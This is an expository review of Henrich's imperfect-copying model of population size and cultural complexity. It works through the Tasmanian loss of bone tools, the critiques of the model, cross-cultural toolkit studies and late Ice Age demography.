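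N enters the formula only as a logarithm, so doubling the number of learners adds 0.69b to the change in skill per generation, whether it takes them from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million. In Kremer's model, doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology. The number of learners needed to sustain a skill rises steeply with its difficulty, measured by a/b. A skill with a ratio of 7 needs about 620 learners, one with 8 needs 1,670 and one with 9 needs 4,550. A drop from 4,000 learners to 1,000 therefore endangers only skills with ratios between about 7.5 and 8.9. Easier skills keep improving, as the stone tools did, and even 4,000 learners could not have sustained harder ones.

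Henrich uses the model to explain why lost skills did not return. People may reinvent a skill many times, but below the critical number each revival fades, because most of the inventor's pupils do worse than the inventor and too few do better. If a few unlucky deaths had ended fishing, someone should have reinvented it in the next 4,000 years. Chance deaths also don't explain why the hardest skills would be lost first. Henrich contrasts the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, with palawa women's diving for shellfish. Making an arrow took 14 steps, seven tools and ten materials, and small errors ruined it. Diving took strength and practice, but a learner probably gained less from watching the best diver.

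The speed of the decline is harder to match. With 1,000 learners, the best person begins 6.9b above the average. At 0.52b a generation, the average falls by 6.9b in about thirteen generations, or roughly 330 years, but the decline of bone tools lasted several thousand years. Either the skill was only just below its threshold, or the basic formula leaves out whatever caused the losses.

Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, point out that Henrich's formula does not by itself support his claim about toolkits, because it describes how well people perform one skill whose difficulty never changes. To explain simpler toolkits, Henrich also has to assume that people abandon a skill for an easier one once they perform it badly enough. He also needs the population to have had skills close to the limit of what it could sustain, since otherwise it could shrink without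 losing any. And a badly made bone point may be easier to copy. If so, the craft's difficulty would fall along with its quality, and the craft might settle at a lower standard, which would be a milder decline than the complete disappearance he set out to explain.

### Eight hundred people or twenty thousand

Henrich assumed a population of 4,000 at contact. He halved this because men and women learned different crafts, and halved it again to leave out children. That left 1,000 learners, or 800 without older people who were unlikely to learn anything new. So he counted about one person in five as a learner of any given skill.

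The figure of 4,000 comes from Rhys Jones, who counted at least 53 bands, added 50 to 70 per cent for bands that colonists destroyed before anyone recorded them, and assumed 50 people in each. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart's history of the subject lists other estimates from 800 to 20,000. Two colonists put the number at about 7,000 in 1815, and the newspaper owner Henry Melville, a critic of the colonial government, put it at 20,000 in 1833. Estimates dropped sharply after the government deported the survivors. In 1843 a Quaker visitor, James Backhouse, supposed that there had never been more than 1,000. The economic historian Noel Butlin later estimated 9,000, allowing for infertility caused by sexually transmitted diseases since the 1790s. Estimates based on how much food the land could supply range from under 3,000 to almost 10,000, but they are probably too low because they leave out much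 of what people took from the sea. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart conclude that the higher figures are more likely.

The table applies the one-in-five rule to the skill with a/b of 8.

| Estimate | People | Learners | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 800 | 160 | −2.35b |
| Rhys Jones (midpoint) | 4,000 | 800 | −0.74b |
| Colonists in 1815 | 7,000 | 1,400 | −0.18b |
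| Butlin | 9,000 | 1,800 | +0.07b |
| Melville | 20,000 | 4,000 | +0.87b |

In the model, the skill starts to improve once the population exceeds about 8,400 people. If Butlin's population estimate was right, the palawa were numerous enough to keep this skill, and if Melville's was right, they would have improved it steadily.

A large population would not refute the model, though. Before the sea rose, Tasmanians could also learn from mainlanders. If isolation had cut the pool from 20,000 learners to 4,000, skills with a/b between about 8.9 and 10.5 would have been at risk instead. Nobody has measured a or b for any palawa craft, so almost any population can fit the evidence if the ratio is chosen to suit it. All these estimates are also for around 1800, more than 3,000 years after the bone tools disappeared.

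The number of learners depends on connectedness too. Henrich treats the whole island as one pool of learners, because European practices spread across it quickly. Rhys Jones divided the population into nine large groupings of bands. If people had learned only from members of their own grouping, even a population of 20,000 would have been split into pools of about 440 learners, and the example skill would have declined in all of them.

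### Learning from parents, the majority or the best

Henrich's model assumes that every learner copies the most skilled person, which is unrealistic: not every young net-maker on an island will find the best one. Dwight Read objected to this assumption in 2006, along with the use of the Gumbel curve, and Andersson and Read later observed that the expert would also have to train an entire generation. Henrich argues that the assumption works against his conclusion, because if skills decay even when everyone copies the best person, they will decay faster when people choose less well.

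The philosopher Krist Vaesen tested both assumptions in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012). He replaced the Gumbel curve with the ordinary bell curve and found that the model largely held up, with smaller populations still sustaining only easier skills. The difference between the curves is considerable in the range that matters here, though Vaesen called it subtle. By his formula, a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 lowers the hardest sustainable skill by about a third as much as under the Gumbel curve. Vaesen also agreed that copying the best is a fair assumption for explaining a loss of skills, but thought it unfair for explaining a gain. His main criticism was of a later model of the late Ice Age that used it to explain a gain.

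Four years later he and three archaeologists were much more critical. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) ran new simulations in which learners copied only their parent of the same sex, and found that population size had no effect on skill. They also cited Vaesen's 2012 simulations, in which population size had no effect when learners copied the most common behaviour, and mattered only within a limited range of sizes when they copied at random. These findings weaken Henrich's defence that copying the best is a cautious assumption. That holds for testing whether skills will decline, but not for testing whether a smaller population caused the decline, because population size makes no difference under some other ways of learning.

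He had already dealt with part of this in 2004. If learners copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise, his formula becomes

change in average skill = p[−a + b(0.577 + ln N)]

The critical number is the same for any p above zero, and p affects only how fast skill changes. When p is zero, skill does not change. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in 2016, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the simulations in which people copied only their parents therefore confirmed what the equation already implied. A low p would also help explain why bone tools disappeared slowly. If people copied the best only a tenth of the time, the 330-year fall in the example would take about 3,300 years.

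But multiplying the whole bracket by p also shrinks the transmission loss, which assumes that children match their parents on average and fall short only when copying experts. If they also fall short of their parents, improvements depend mainly on the pN people who learn from the best, and the critical number rises to roughly N*/p. With half the learners copying the best, the example skill would need about 3,350 learners instead of 1,670. Parental learning therefore matters more than the equation implies, although population size still has an effect as long as some people copy experts.

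Fieldwork can test whether people copy the best members of their group. Vaesen and colleagues cite several studies in which people in small societies learned mainly from their parents, and others in which they learned from uncles, siblings or unrelated adults, depending on the society and the skill. They conclude that there are no grounds for assuming that any ancient population copied its best members.

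Henrich and colleagues read many of the same studies as evidence that children first learn the basics from their parents and later copy someone else if that person is clearly better. People asked where they learned something may name only their first teacher. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but the same study reported that young men learned elephant hunting from great hunters and healing from respected shamans. The Aka had also recently taken up the crossbow, which their parents could not have taught them. Among other people in the Congo Basin, adults' food taboos no longer matched those of their parents, although people commonly believed that taboos came from parents.

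They answer that people combine copying the majority with other rules. For example, a young hunter might pick the three best hunters in camp and do what two of them do. In laboratory tasks where one option clearly paid better, people tended to follow success rather than the majority.

The fieldwork suggests that learners copy skilled people to some extent, which is enough for population size to matter in the model. It does not support the assumption that learners always find and copy the most skilled person. None of the fieldwork was done among the palawa, and nobody recorded how they taught crafts in comparable detail.

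The closest thing to a measurement of a and b comes from Tonga, where the anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women learning a difficult weaving technique. Henrich and colleagues report that the weavers copied skilled people outside their families, and that their results fit a Gumbel distribution better than a normal one. They also report that, by Bell's estimates, the skill could plausibly be lost if the teachers were not good enough. Tongans had stopped using the technique after European contact, and the women were reconstructing it from a tattered piece in a museum.

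### Bone points, baskets and canoes

Vaesen and colleagues argue that the palawa lost a simple skill and kept harder ones, the opposite of what should have happened if a shrinking pool of learners caused the loss. Bone points are the only artefacts the palawa are known to have stopped making. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the broken end on a rough surface. The palawa still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes, waterproof shelters and some demanding stone tools after they gave up bone points. They mined and processed ochre, pierced shells for necklaces and held elaborate funerals. They also kept a large repertoire of songs, dances and stories, many of which must have taken longer to learn than how to make a bone point.

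This is the most damaging objection to the Tasmanian case. In the model, a population with enough learners to keep making canoes also has enough to keep any easier skill. If bone points were easier to make than canoes, Tasmanians must have lost them for some reason other than a shortage of learners.

Henrich and colleagues set the Tasmanian evidence aside for a separate paper, saying that the wider theory depends little on one example. In a footnote, they answer briefly that bone tools have to be considered as part of a whole set of techniques. If people forget how to make bowstrings, for example, their bows stop working altogether, and their knowledge of arrow shafts and feathers becomes useless. Similarly, bone points might have disappeared because people could no longer make the clothes, nets or traps that required them. Andersson and Read themselves mention suggestions that the later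 points were used to make nets or box traps. The reply is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from bone points, which archaeologists have dug up, to skills that they can only infer.

The two sides also describe the surviving crafts differently. Vaesen and colleagues write of seaworthy canoes, while Henrich writes of crude canoe-rafts that women sometimes had to pull along while swimming. He says the bone tools became worse as well as rarer, as would be expected if skill was falling. Andersson and Read find no evidence that the tools' quality declined after the island was isolated. Experiments in which present-day learners try to copy each object could settle which were hardest to copy, and Henrich himself suggested them.

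People can also respond to falling skill in ways the model leaves out, such as practising more. In an example from Vaesen and colleagues, a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets loses some members to disease, and the rest catch only 90. They might turn to hand lines, as the model assumes, but with fewer people to feed they might instead keep the nets and accept the smaller catch, or trade, or store more food.

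The Inuit of Angmaksalik in eastern Greenland are another problem for Henrich's model. They numbered about 400, and Andersson and Read describe one of the group's harpoons, which had 36 parts. By the one-in-five rule, the group had about 80 learners, fewer than even the lowest estimate for the palawa. Andersson and Read report that Henrich now attributes the complexity of Inuit tools to their environment. If so, a hard environment can lead people to make complex tools even when they have few learners, and one cannot infer from simple tools alone that a people had too few learners.

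### Climate, food and Tierra del Fuego

Perhaps the palawa stopped making bone tools and catching fish because they no longer needed to. Andersson and Read argue that, with one exception, bone points on the island date from extremely cold periods, when people needed more clothing. After the Ice Age ended, the palawa needed less clothing, though they still wore simple skin cloaks in the colder months. The exception matters because points made in a mild climate must have had another use. The archaeologist R. L. Vanderwal had earlier suggested instead that people gave up clothes as the climate cooled again, because grease and ochre protected them better.

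The argument that fishing wasn't worth the effort starts from diet. According to a 1911 account, the palawa had more than enough protein but were badly short of carbohydrates. Shellfish contain some carbohydrate, and fat can partly make up for a lack of it. Andersson and Read describe the fish at some early sites as a single lean species, which offered neither carbohydrate nor fat, so catching it may have been a waste of effort. The palawa got most of their fat from seabirds, seals and other coastal foods, according to Byard and Maxwell-Stewart. However, Henrich cites an analysis that found up to 30 species of fish, including some that people probably needed traps to catch. He also asks why a people would give up fishing altogether when it might have helped them in a bad season.

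His general reply is to look at similar places. The Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego lived about ten degrees further south than the palawa, in a cold, wet and windy climate. They too hunted seals, birds and land mammals and gathered shellfish. But they had bows, slings, bird snares, seal nets, baited fishing lines, detachable harpoons and four kinds of barbed spear. They made awls and arrowheads from bone. The Yahgan paddled sewn bark canoes, and people wore capes, leggings and moccasins. They also used grease, often on the skins they wore.

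So such tools can be useful on a cold coast, which is a good answer to Vanderwal. Andersson and Read say that Tasmania became warmer, so the example of Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, is a weaker answer to them. The possum-skin cloaks of southern Australia are more relevant to their argument, because people there kept their warm clothing in a milder climate than the palawa had.

Henrich explains the Fuegians' larger toolkit by their population, at least twice Tasmania's, and by their contact with peoples to the north, whose baskets, cradles and clothing resembled theirs. If there were 4,000 palawa, that ratio implies at least 8,000 Fuegians. But if there were 9,000 palawa, as Butlin thought, the two populations could have been about the same size. Contact would then be the main difference between them, which would still fit a theory about effective populations but would provide little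 evidence about the effect of census numbers. The Fuegians also lacked pottery, fishhooks and spear-throwers, which Henrich attributes to their partial isolation.

The palawa may instead have invested in different skills. Andersson and Read cite an argument by the archaeologist Timothy Taylor that people can rely on trained bodies and knowledge rather than equipment, which they would have to carry, repair and replace. Taylor sees this strategy in Tasmania and Tierra del Fuego. The women's diving is an example. If he is right, a short list of tools is a poor measure of how much the palawa knew.

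Henrich and colleagues accept that population is not the only influence, and that clothing and housing will vary with latitude however many learners there are. In 2004 Henrich identified a weakness in the environmental explanations, which is that most of them deal with one item at a time. A full account would have to explain the absence of bone tools, barbed spears, nets, warm clothes and fishing together. That demand is fair only if the palawa once had all these things, and the evidence is missing for most of them.

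### Could the palawa make fire?

According to an old claim, the palawa could keep a fire burning but could not light one. Henrich mentions this in a note as a possible further loss, but adds that research by the botanist Beth Gott had put the claim in serious doubt. Her 2002 article is subtitled *Absence of Evidence is Not Evidence*. Henrich concludes that at least some groups could probably make fire when Europeans arrived. The claim should not count as evidence for his model. The palawa were certainly expert in using fire. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart describe how the palawa regularly burned the land to keep it open for the marsupials they hunted, and how colonists then seized the resulting grassland for their sheep.

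### Canoes in Oceania

People on other islands may have lost skills too. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers collected cases in Oceania in which people seemed to have given up canoes, pottery or bows and arrows although they had the materials to make them. The people of the Torres Islands, in the far north of what is now Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but when Rivers did his fieldwork they had only bamboo catamarans, too flimsy for fishing or for leaving the group. It is difficult to argue that islanders had no use for a good canoe, so this example avoids some of the doubts about bone points. But Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is not detailed enough to favour any particular model.

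People on the neighbouring Banks Islands had also stopped making canoes, but by the mid-nineteenth century people on the largest island were gradually learning to build them again. According to the model, a lost skill should not return while the number of learners stays below the critical level. Either the island had enough learners, or they had found someone outside their group to learn from.

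## Toolkits of small societies and the late Ice Age: do numbers predict complexity?

Tasmania and the Torres Islands are single cases, and a people can give up a tool for many reasons. If the number of learners generally matters, larger societies should have more tools, or more elaborate ones, than smaller societies in similar surroundings. Several teams have tested this with ethnographers' descriptions of small societies, and their results conflict. Larger farming and fishing societies tend to have richer toolkits, but most studies of foragers find that toolkits vary with the environment rather than with population. Archaeologists also disagree about whether population explains why complex tools and art appeared at very different times in different parts of the world during the late Ice Age.

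### Counting tools and their parts

Most of the comparisons use a method that the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt published in the 1970s. He counted the tools that people use directly to get food, and then the physically distinct parts of those tools. A digging stick is one tool with one part. A spear with a shaft, a stone point and a binding is one tool with three parts, and the 36-part Inuit harpoon is also one tool. The number of tools measures how rich a toolkit is, and the number of parts measures how complex it is.

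According to *Data from: Technological complexity and combinatorial invention in small-scale societies*, the number of tools in ethnographic toolkits grows roughly as the number of different parts raised to the power 0.7. A society with twice as many kinds of part therefore tends to have about 60 per cent more tools.

Oswalt's method leaves out clothing, medicine, songs and skills that need no equipment, such as the palawa women's diving. Also, a more complex tool does not always work better. Vaesen and colleagues cite the floats that Inuit hunters tied to a harpoon to stop a seal from diving. Each float adds a part, but beyond a certain number, extra floats only make the harpoon awkward to use. Henrich and colleagues defend part counts as a reasonable stand-in for difficulty, provided that more parts make a tool harder to learn or remember. They add that if the counts are useless, so are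 the studies that found no effect of population, which also rely on them.

A link between population and toolkits would not prove Henrich's model of imperfect copying. Henrich and colleagues cite a model by Laurent Lehmann and others in which people may learn only from their parents, and larger populations still keep more tools. In that model, small groups lose tools by chance, not through a decline in skill.

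### Ten societies in Oceania

Islands are a good place to look for such a link because the sea limits contact. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing and shellfishing tools of ten societies around the time of early European contact. The smallest, on Malekula in what is now Vanuatu, had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool. The largest, Hawaii, had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii's tools were also more complex, averaging between six and seven parts, compared with about three on Malekula.

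Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five and a half times as many tools. Across all ten societies, a doubling of population went with about 20 per cent more tools. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for about 65 per cent of the variation in the number of tools. It still accounts for about half when Hawaii, which is so much larger than the rest that it might have produced the result by itself, is left out.

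Kline and Boyd also classed five of the societies as having frequent contact with other islands and five as having little. Four of the five well-connected societies had more tools than expected for their population, and four of the five isolated ones had fewer. This fits the theory, though with ten cases it could easily be due to chance. The exceptions are also large. Chuuk and the Trobriand Islands each had frequent contact and between 8,000 and 9,200 people, yet Chuuk had 40 kinds of tool and the Trobriands had 19.

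Better fishing gear could feed more people, so complex toolkits might cause larger populations instead of the reverse. This is less of a worry in Oceania than elsewhere, because an island's size and the quality of its farmland limit its population whatever its people fish with. But larger islands may also have more kinds of coast and reef, and so more uses for different tools.

### Farmers, foragers and the risk of going hungry

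In a larger study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) looked beyond Oceania and fishing. They counted the tools of 40 farming and herding peoples in Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania, including equipment for irrigating fields, scaring off birds and preparing food for storage. Population accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the number of parts, with all three measured on a logarithmic scale.

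The researchers also tested the main rival explanation, environmental risk, which holds that people make more specialised and elaborate tools where failing to get food is more likely or more dangerous. If a hunter who misses a seal may not see another for days, a harpoon that fails less often is worth a lot of work, but a simple spear is enough where food is plentiful all year.

Nobody can measure that risk directly, so researchers use rainfall, plant growth or a figure called effective temperature, which describes how warm it is at the start and end of the growing season. If W is the average temperature of the warmest month in degrees Celsius and C that of the coldest, then

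effective temperature = (18W − 10C) / (W − C + 8)

Effective temperature is 23.6 for a tropical place with monthly averages between 25 and 27 degrees, and 9.6 for a place where they range from −22 to 8 degrees. Among the 40 farming and herding peoples, neither effective temperature nor rainfall predicted the toolkit once the researchers had controlled for population.

Studies of foragers gave the opposite result. In 2005 Collard and two other colleagues found that effective temperature and plant growth predicted the toolkits of 20 foraging peoples from several continents, but population did not. Dwight Read reanalysed the data and also found no effect of population. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, Read (2012) argues that foragers' tools depend on the combination of risk and how often people move camp. People who move often have to carry whatever they own, so they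 have a reason to keep few tools even where elaborate ones would help. Read also offers the Polar Inuit of Greenland as a second counterexample to Henrich's model. They were as few as the Angmaksalik and also made complex tools.

Collard and others then studied the peoples of western North America in the early period of European contact. The overview article *Tool use as adaptation* reports that toolkits there were richer in riskier environments. A study of stone points from prehistoric Texas also found more support for risk than for population as an explanation.

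In 2016, Vaesen and colleagues, who include Collard, found eight studies that tested population against at least one other explanation. Two supported an effect of population: Kline and Boyd's and the study of 40 farming and herding peoples. Of the six that did not, four linked toolkits only to risk, one linked them to risk and mobility, and one concluded that changes in ecological and demographic conditions were a more likely cause than population size.

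The count of two studies in favour and six against makes the evidence look more one-sided than it is. Henrich and colleagues point out that three of the six used the same or very similar data on foragers, and that another contained no statistical test. That leaves about three separate datasets that count against population size as a predictor of complexity: foragers worldwide, western North America and Texas. The two favourable studies also overlap, since both include Malekula, Tikopia and Chuuk.

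The worldwide forager sample was also too small to rule out an effect. With 20 societies, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Among the farmers and herders, the correlation between population and the number of tools was 0.52. If it were equally strong among foragers, the result from a sample of 20 societies would fall short of significance about one time in three. The correlation among foragers is probably weaker, because their populations differ less in size. The largest in the sample had about 12,000 people, while some of the farming populations had millions.

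Collard and colleagues accept both sets of findings as real and offer three possible explanations. Population size may matter more for food producers than for foragers. Foragers may have stronger customs of sharing information, which would make up for their small numbers. Or population size may have no effect until it passes a threshold near the upper limit for foraging societies. The narrow range of forager population sizes could account for the difference without any threshold.

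Risk does not always predict toolkits either. Besides the farmers and herders, Vaesen and colleagues mention a study of the Pacific Northwest in which it did not. They conclude that risk, too, is probably not a universal cause.

### Specialists

Large societies also tend to have specialists. A full-time blacksmith can master techniques that nobody could learn while also farming, hunting and building houses. Vaesen and colleagues argue that this could explain why larger farming societies have more tools, and that neither of the favourable studies allowed for it. Specialisation reduces the effective population for each craft, since only a few people practise it. If toolkits still grow richer, the cause cannot be a larger pool of learners for each skill.

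The link between population size and specialisation is well supported. In *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023) counted how many of eight activities, such as metalworking, pottery and boat building, were done by a skilled minority in each of 900 societies. Larger populations had more of these specialities, even after the researchers allowed for related languages and the productivity of the land.

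Their model suggests why specialisation helps only large groups. Dividing a population into separate crafts lets it hold more knowledge than any one person can remember, but leaves fewer people to preserve each craft. With the values they chose, a population divided into ten crafts has more tools than an undivided one only if it has more than 813 people. Specialisation also makes the number of tools more sensitive to changes in population size. When the modelled population varied between 600 and 1,000, the undivided population had between 2,140 and 2,850 tools, while the divided one had between 1,520 and 3,580.

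Henrich and colleagues reply that specialisation is part of the process they describe. As knowledge builds up, it exceeds what one person can learn, so people divide it among themselves. Their example is wheel-shaped pottery in the Levant in the fifth and third millennia BC, which a small number of potters made only for an elite. When the elite fell, the technique vanished, although it was more efficient than shaping pots by hand. It became permanent only after many more potters had learned it. But if large populations have more tools mainly because they support more specialists, the toolkit studies provide little evidence about copying errors.

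### Who learns from whom

The main reply to the forager studies is that they used census counts instead of the effective population. Henrich and colleagues compare them to counting the kinds of tool in each American city and finding no relation to the city's size. That result would be unsurprising, because people in a small city can buy and learn to use the same tools as people in a large one.

They support this with evidence from western North America. The Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California used the same shell money, which came from the coast of British Columbia and reached them through trade with other peoples. Baskets, obsidian and the bow and arrow also spread widely across the region. The study of western North America nevertheless treated the three peoples as separate cases, along with nine groups of Shoshone and four of Paiute. Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together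 and shared yearly rituals. According to one of the study's data sources, its author drew the boundaries between groups for convenience.

The Texas study has a similar problem. It attributes changes in stone points to risk, but the bow and arrow had reached Texas from outside. People there could not have adopted the bow when they did without a chain of contact with others who already had it, however useful it might have been. Australia had no bows, yet it is hard to believe that nobody there would have found one useful in 50,000 years.

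The census figures are poor. Most of the forager studies took theirs from a compilation by the archaeologist Lewis Binford. Henrich and colleagues checked his figures for 15 Californian and neighbouring peoples against an earlier review that kept only figures based on actual counts. Binford's figure matched the review's for only one people and was usually too low. For the North Foothills Yokuts, he gave 360 people and the review gave 3,900. For the Mono Lake Paiute, he gave 170 and the review gave 7,032. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the two sets of figures is only about 0.3, though it rises to about 0.8 without those two peoples. Errors of this size make a real effect of population size much harder to detect.

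Collard and colleagues found a clear effect of population among farmers and herders, even though they used raw population estimates that ignored contact between groups. They argue that contact is therefore unlikely to explain why such estimates fail to predict toolkit complexity among foragers. Henrich and colleagues respond that the farming groups are much better units of analysis. Many have their own language, marry among themselves and defend a territory, and several live on islands or behind mountains and deserts.

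That is true of Tikopia, a remote island, or of the Mapuche, between the Andes and the Pacific. But it is a weak defence of the whole sample, which also includes Korea and Vietnam, both of which had exchanged people, crops and crafts with China for many centuries. If contact makes the Hupa's population size meaningless, it should also cast doubt on Korea's. It is also least certain among farmers whether larger populations lead to more complex tools or the reverse, because ploughs and irrigation allow far more people to live on the same land.

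### How rare contact can hide the effect of population

Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*, used a simulation to find out how much contact it takes to disturb the relation between population and tools. In their model, each of N people has a small chance of inventing a tool in each step of time, and a tool that proves useful may catch on. The group can also lose any tool it has, with a probability that falls as the group grows. The number of tools, x, settles where gains equal losses:

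P_inv β N = P_loss x / N

P_inv is each person's chance of inventing something, β is the average chance that an invention catches on, and P_loss sets the rate of loss. With the researchers' values of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.1, the equation becomes x = 0.001N². This gives 40 tools for an isolated group of 200 people and 160 for one of 400.

Now suppose that people occasionally move between these two groups, each bringing knowledge of all their home group's tools. Someone moves from the larger group to the smaller one only about once in 500 steps, but the smaller group's toolkit still grows from 40 tools to about 135, as many as an isolated group of 367 people would have. Such rare visits have this effect because a group of 200 loses any given tool on average only once in 2,000 steps, so several visitors arrive before it has forgotten what the first one taught.

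The larger group lacks about 55 of the smaller group's 135 tools, which is more than the smaller group had in total when it was alone. Some of these are the smaller group's own inventions, which seldom spread because few people leave a small group. The others came from the larger group, which later lost them.

In this model, two groups of the same size can have very different toolkits depending on which other groups they meet, which could explain why the empirical studies disagree. The researchers expect population size to predict toolkits only where groups are isolated enough to forget what visitors taught them before the next visitors arrive, or where all the groups have similar patterns of contact. Remote islands are the most likely places to meet the first condition. The peoples of California probably meet neither condition, because their neighbouring groups varied widely in size.

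The researchers offer this as proof that the mechanism can work and say that the model's migration rates have no particular anthropological meaning. The model probably exaggerates the effect. In it, a group twice as large has four times as many tools, but in Kline and Boyd's data it has only about 20 per cent more, so real neighbours would have less to teach. Visitors may also fail to pass on what they know, since a man who has used a canoe all his life may not be able to build one.

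### Can anyone test the effective-population reply?

In 2004, before most of these studies appeared, Henrich defined his theory in terms of people who learn from one another, so he did not invent the distinction to escape their results. But defenders of the theory can easily use it to explain away any result. They can say that a large population with few tools was poorly connected, or that a small one with many, as in Greenland, had unrecorded contacts. The work of Ben-Oren and colleagues makes this problem worse, because contact too rare for archaeologists to detect could still matter.

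Researchers can test the reply by measuring contact separately, before they count tools. Traded obsidian and shells, marriage records and shared words can show which groups were in touch. Researchers could then add the population of each group's neighbours to the comparison. If Ben-Oren and colleagues are right, groups with populous neighbours should have more tools than groups of the same size with less populous neighbours. If a sample with reliable figures doesn't show this difference, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

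Collard and colleagues tried to detect contact between neighbouring groups in western North America by checking whether they had similar numbers of tools. Henrich and colleagues object that two groups can have 20 tools each with none in common. They prefer to measure the share of tools that two groups have in common, and cite a study of many of the same peoples in which Peter Jordan and Stephen Shennan found that groups living closer together had more similar technology, even after allowing for ecology. This is evidence that ideas spread between the groups, but it does not show that better-connected groups had more tools, which the theory predicts.

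Language may offer a cleaner test, because people seldom pick up words from another language as easily as they copy a basket. In 2015, Lindell Bromham and colleagues compared basic vocabulary in Polynesian languages. Larger populations gained new words faster, and smaller ones lost words faster. This fits the theory, and reverse causation is unlikely, since more words for common things would not make a population grow. But words are easy to learn, so their loss resembles the chance losses in Lehmann's model more than the decline of a difficult craft.

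For now, the effective-population reply shows that the forager studies are weak tests of whether population affects toolkit complexity, but it doesn't make their results evidence for such an effect. The studies that do find an effect suggest that it is real but modest, and that other influences account for much of the difference between toolkits.

### Art and complex tools in the late Ice Age

The most ambitious use of the theory is to explain the Upper Palaeolithic transition, when finely made blades, bone tools, ornaments and art became common in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago. Many of the same things had appeared in southern Africa about 90,000 years ago and then disappeared. Some researchers had proposed that a change in the human brain made the new behaviour possible, but that does not easily explain why it appeared so much earlier in some places or why it vanished.

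In *Late Pleistocene demography and the appearance of modern human behavior*, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas (2009) proposed that population density and migration explain why modern human behavior appeared. They adapted Henrich's model by dividing the population into many small groups and letting people migrate between them. In the model, children first learn from a parent and may then learn from someone else. They are more likely to choose a more skilled person, but they don't always choose the best one.

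In their simulations, skill built up further when the groups lived closer together or people migrated more. Density and migration have much the same effect because both let a learner meet more people worth copying. Burke, Grove and colleagues (2025) explain in *The archaeology of climate change* that people in denser or more mobile populations meet more often, and that climate and landscape influence both density and mobility. A drought could therefore lower skill by scattering people, even if it killed nobody, so environmental and demographic explanations need not exclude each other.

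Powell and colleagues then estimated the critical density below which a population could not maintain the new technology. They used genetic estimates of Europe's population at the start of its transition to set this threshold, then estimated when other regions reached it. Sub-Saharan Africa reached it around the time the new behaviour first appeared there. This match is the interesting result, because Europe cannot count as a success when it was used to set the threshold, much as Kremer used the Old World to set his constant.

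Other regions fit less well. Vaesen and colleagues argue that the model implies skill should rise whenever population does, not only when it reaches a critical density. They compared the dates again this way and found mismatches in sub-Saharan Africa, northern and central Asia, southern Asia and Australia. Henrich and colleagues, who include Powell, Shennan and Thomas, reply that the model never implied that any increase, however small, would immediately produce Upper Palaeolithic technology. They also consider the population estimates for northern, central and southern Asia unreliable, for reasons they gave in 2009. The first reply is fair, but accepting the second leaves very few regions in which to test the idea.

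### Genes and shellfish as records of population

Newer genetic estimates make the European case look much weaker. Powell and colleagues used mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. In 2014 Stephan Schiffels and Richard Durbin published estimates based on whole genomes. According to Vaesen and colleagues, these place Europe's transition at the time when its population was smallest. They also show African populations shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when the new behaviour appeared there. If both estimates are right, the timing of complex technology in both regions conflicts with the theory.

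Henrich and colleagues question whether genes can reveal population size at all in such cases. The methods estimate how long ago two people's stretches of DNA had a common ancestor. Two lines of descent tend to take longer to meet in a large population, but they also take longer if the population consists of isolated groups. In 2016, Olivier Mazet and others showed mathematically that researchers using any such method then available could confuse a change in population size with a change in mixing between groups.

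When isolated groups begin to meet and intermarry, the genetic estimate of their population falls, but in Powell's model their skills improve. Europe's apparent low point could therefore reflect either better contact between groups or a real shortage of people. This ambiguity makes the new estimates weaker evidence against the theory, but it also weakens the evidence that Powell and colleagues had offered for it. They had tried to limit the problem by relying only on regions whose peoples were known to have mixed. Henrich and colleagues accept that genetic estimates will be of limited use here until someone can separate the effect of population size from that of mixing.

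Shellfish provide evidence of past population size that doesn't depend on genes. Limpets and sea snails keep growing as they age, so when more people gather them, fewer reach full size. Richard Klein and Teresa Steele measured shells that people had left along the South African coast. Vaesen and colleagues report that Klein's group found no link between population and the occasional early appearances of complex behaviour, and no long rise in population that could have led up to the Later Stone Age, which began about 50,000 years ago. Shells from before that date were consistently larger than later ones, which suggests that few people were gathering them.

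The population rose sharply close to the start of the Later Stone Age, according to Klein and Steele. More people may have produced better technology, or better technology may have fed more people, and the dates are not precise enough to show which came first. The early beads and engraved ochre are a clearer problem for the theory, since people made them while the population was still small. Powell's model could still explain them if groups were in unusually close contact, but limpet sizes don't measure how much contact groups had.

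### Networks among living foragers

Studies of living foragers can at least show how far a person's contacts extend beyond the camp, which usually has only a few dozen members. Kim Hill, Brian Wood and colleagues (2014) interviewed Hadza people in Tanzania and Ache people in Paraguay about their dealings with adults of the same sex from other bands. They estimated that a man would watch more than 300 other men make tools in his lifetime. A male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males. Ritual ties linked people from different bands more than kinship did.

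So the size of a camp is a very poor guide to how many people its members can learn from. But these links are between bands of a single people, the Hadza, who number only about a thousand. The reply to the forager studies also depends on plenty of learning between different peoples, for which California's trade networks are better evidence.

Andrea Migliano and colleagues (2017) gave small wireless sensors to Agta people in the Philippines and BaYaka people in the Congo to record who spent time near whom within camps. A few close friendships between unrelated families connected the whole camp, so information could reach everyone in few steps. These friendships were also a better predictor than family ties of who shared knowledge. But friends may have become close because they already knew the same things.

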